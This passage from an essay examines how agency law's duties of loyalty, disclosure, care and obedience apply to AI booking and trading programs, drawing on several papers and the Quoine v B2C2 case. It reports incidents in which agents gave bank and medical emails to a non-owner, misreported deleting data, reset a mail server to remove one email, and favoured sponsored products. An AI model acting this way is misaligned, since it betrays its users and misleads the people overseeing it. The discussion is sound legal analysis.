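The program finds seats at 450 and 425 euros and books the more expensive one because the developer has a deal with that airline. (Riedl and Desai use the same prices, in dollars, for an online purchase.) The traveller doesn't know the cheaper seat exists. If Felix had done this, he would have breached his duty of loyalty. With the program, it is unclear who owes her that duty, and she has no contract with most of the companies involved.

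Cheong and colleagues go on to argue that each of an agent's main duties presupposes something that the program lacks.

| Duty | What it presupposes | What can go wrong with the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent acts only for the principal | The developer's instruction favours a partner, or text on a website redirects the program |
| Disclosure | The agent knows what it did and why | The program's explanation of its choice doesn't match the process that produced it |
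| Care | A shared standard of competent work, which the agent reliably meets | Nobody has defined a careful booking program, and the same request may succeed one day and fail the next |
| Obedience | The agent follows lawful instructions, refuses unlawful ones and knows who is giving them | The program overlooks the price limit, or obeys a stranger using the traveller's name |

They support this with recent incidents and experiments. In one study, most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another, agents handed over 124 emails containing information such as bank details and medical records after someone who wasn't their owner described the request as urgent. One agent told a researcher it had deleted certain names from memory, but it had only removed them from a file and still had them in its current session. Another reset a whole mail server to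 delete a single email.

Cheong and colleagues, like Kolt, think the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a program. They regard this as the main difference between programs and human agents, because the law uses a human agent's self-interest to keep him loyal.

The obvious alternative is to sue a company. Under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Courts decide what falls within that scope partly by considering whether the employee was serving his own purposes. They may treat drunkenness as within the scope of a sailor's employment but not a truck driver's. Cheong and colleagues say that such tests don't clearly apply to a program that doesn't drink, tire or have private motives. The traveller would also have to show which company's decision caused her loss, and the evidence is on the companies'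 computers.

### How much of the argument survives

The number of parties is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the law treats them as a chain of principal-agent pairs, as Cheong and colleagues acknowledge. Felix, for example, may work for a travel firm that uses a booking agency in Vienna. The traveller's legal agent could be the company that sells the booking service, with the program as its instrument. A company can consent to the role, owe her loyalty and pay damages. It would have breached its duty of loyalty by steering her to the 450-euro seat for its own benefit.

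In practice, the company probably won't consent to be the user's agent, and it can state in its terms of service that it is nobody's agent. Cheong and colleagues want developers to tell users plainly that the products owe them no loyalty, much as financial advisers disclose whether they are fiduciaries. That would be more honest than selling an "agent" and disclaiming the duties in small print, but the traveller would still have no remedy for the 25 euros.

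The argument from the four duties rests partly on failures that better engineering may remove, and Cheong and colleagues accept that these may look different in a year. I think its standard for disclosure is also too high. The law requires Felix to tell the traveller about the cheaper seat, but not to give an accurate account of what happened in his brain, which he couldn't do either. A harness that saves every fare the program finds would give her the information she needs, whether or not the model can explain its own workings.

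Desai and Riedl take this approach further. They agree that a program isn't a legal agent and that penalties won't discipline it. They use agency law as a specification, a list of harms to prevent and goals to meet, and then look for technical ways to satisfy it. Much of their case depends on APIs, the fixed sets of requests through which one company's software deals with another's. Whatever the booking program plans, it can't buy a ticket unless the airline's system accepts the order and the payment service releases the money.

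For the traveller's booking, the duties might become these design rules:

* **Authority:** The payment service rejects any charge above her limit.
* **Disclosure to her:** The harness shows her every fare that the program found. Desai and Riedl note that software has little room to disobey such a rule, while a human agent has a great deal.
* **Disclosure to the airline:** A human agent who conceals that he is buying for somebody else becomes a party to the contract himself, which gives him a reason to speak up. A program can't be a party, so the harness sends her name and the limits of its authority with each order.
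* **Loyalty:** Developers train the model to prefer her interests to theirs. Most now train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai think these aims need to include loyalty, since a program could book a seat within her budget, say nothing false and still cheat her.

This works well, and better than a threat of punishment, for limits that somebody can state in advance. But the duty of loyalty exists largely because a principal can't state everything in advance. A $50 spending limit, for example, wouldn't have stopped the real shopping agent that once spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs. The loyalty rule has a further weakness, because the company that would have to build it in profits from the deal with the airline. A legal duty would give the company a reason to build it in.

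### Judging the people behind the program

Many laws make liability depend on what somebody knew or intended. If programs have no intentions, a company might avoid liability by letting programs do what its employees may not. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reply that the law already has two ways of dealing with minds that courts can't inspect.

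The law can ascribe an intention to a person. In the law of intentional torts, someone who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain counts as having desired it. Bob, who burned down his garage knowing that the fire would destroy Alice's car, didn't intend to destroy the car under Ward and colleagues' causal definition, but the law treats him as if he did. The law can instead apply an objective standard, which compares a person's conduct with that of a reasonable person, whatever that person was thinking. A careless driver is liable even if he was doing his best.

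Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where the law would require proof that a human actor had knowledge or purpose, they would have courts ask instead whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care. They also argue that a company that uses a program as a financial adviser should owe its clients the same high standard of care as a human adviser, because replacing a person with software should not lighten anyone's duty.

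Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the law considers people's states of mind for reasons that don't apply to programs. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The rule protects people who would otherwise keep quiet for fear of making an honest mistake. A program has no political liberty and doesn't fall silent out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the protection to it. If a chatbot falsely says that someone committed a list of crimes, they would compare it to a defective product instead of a careless journalist, and ask whether its makers took reasonable precautions.

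This argument is convincing about the program, but less so about the people behind it. A company that is liable for every unreasonable risk of falsehood may withdraw a useful service, and its users would lose something even though the program wouldn't. Ayres and Balkin answer that the law doesn't excuse a malicious human speaker just because listeners wanted to hear him. That is true, but the law does protect an honest speaker, partly for the sake of public debate.

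The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters hadn't shown that the company had acted with negligence or actual malice. The court looked for fault in the company's conduct and state of mind, and didn't need to ask what ChatGPT knew.

Two papers from 2026 suggest ways for courts to go beyond a presumption. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate whether a system has legal status from how the law assigns intent and responsibility for its conduct. They propose factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and apply them to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal fiction for tracing culpability. Under proposals like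 these, evidence about a program's apparent goals could matter in court without making the program a defendant.

### Whose knowledge counted in *Quoine v B2C2*

Objective standards don't help when a rule depends on what a party actually knew and no human was present. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it through a program that copied prices from other exchanges. The program accounted for about 98 per cent of the market-making trades (standing offers to buy and sell). On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which stopped placing orders. Over six days the supply of offers ran down. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether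 for them at the best price available.

The best price came from B2C2, whose trading program normally worked out its prices from other people's offers. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few offers. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold some 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

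Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a mistake by one party can undo a contract if it concerns a fundamental term and the other party knew of it. A weaker form of the rule applies if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake but also behaved unconscionably. But neither side knew that the trades were happening.

Four of the five judges held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output, so each did only what somebody had programmed it to do. The court therefore had to ask whether Boonen wrote the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that. It considered the whole period from the writing of the program until the trades, so that a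 programmer could not discover a mistake, leave the program running and plead ignorance.

Boonen passed this test. He had included the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The trial judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister. The majority also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing them.

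Jonathan Mance dissented. He wrote that the majority's approach required Boonen to have known in advance that *every* sale at his price must result from a mistake, which leaves out the state of the market on the night, normally the most important evidence. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Such a trader would clearly have thought there had been a mistake, since Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have let Quoine undo the trades, since no innocent third party stood to lose.

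The majority found it artificial to imagine a person looking over trades that both sides had chosen to leave to machines. The objection is fair because traders want to know that a completed sale is final. But the majority's own question is useful only if a programmer can foresee roughly what the program will do. The trial judge had already noted that the law would have to develop for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses this problem for systems that can give different outputs for the same input.

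Suppose an airline lists a 400-euro fare at 4 euros by mistake, and a traveller's program buys it. The engineers who trained the model never thought about fares, and the developer only told it to find cheap flights, so a court looking for a programmer who foresaw the mistake would find none. Removing the model's randomness would make the program deterministic, but that wouldn't help, because nobody could have foreseen the purchase from reading its code. Mance's question can still be answered, because any reasonable traveller would see that 4 euros was an error, whoever or whatever had clicked "buy".

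### What companies know

Suppose the program's log contains the line "This price looks like an error, so book before they fix it." If Felix had thought this, the law would generally treat the traveller as knowing it too. Lawyers call this imputation, and DeMott (2003) examines when a principal takes on an agent's knowledge. The law attributes knowledge to companies mainly through imputation. In 1987 a US appeals court approved a jury instruction that if one employee of a bank knows one part of a legal requirement, and others know the other parts, the bank knows them all, even if no individual does.

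The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that this needn't be a fiction. Suppose three directors of an airline vote on whether to cancel the 4-euro ticket. They agree that they may cancel it only if the price was an obvious error and nobody has relied on the ticket.

| | Obvious error? | Nobody relied on it? | May we cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
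| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. To have a coherent position, the board must adopt at least one view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group that does this can have attitudes of its own, which can't be inferred question by question from its members' attitudes. For an interpretationist, this makes it easier to accept that a program has attitudes, because it shows that a believer doesn't need a brain of its own.

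The comparison is weaker in court than it seems. A company's views depend on people who understand the questions, and a judge can ask those people what they knew. With the program, someone must first decide whether the line in the log records anything like knowledge or is only text that often follows a very low price. A court could avoid that question by treating the log as a warning that the provider should have built its system to catch. It would then judge whether the provider took enough care, as Ayres and Balkin recommend.

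Rajagopalan identifies a more basic difference. Corporations, idols and rivers have all acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace, while AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position. Most booking programs come from companies with identifiable directors, but someone could set up a trading program on rented computers, give it a cryptocurrency account and disappear. Making that program a legal person would give plaintiffs a defendant to sue, but they would still have nobody to question about the trades.
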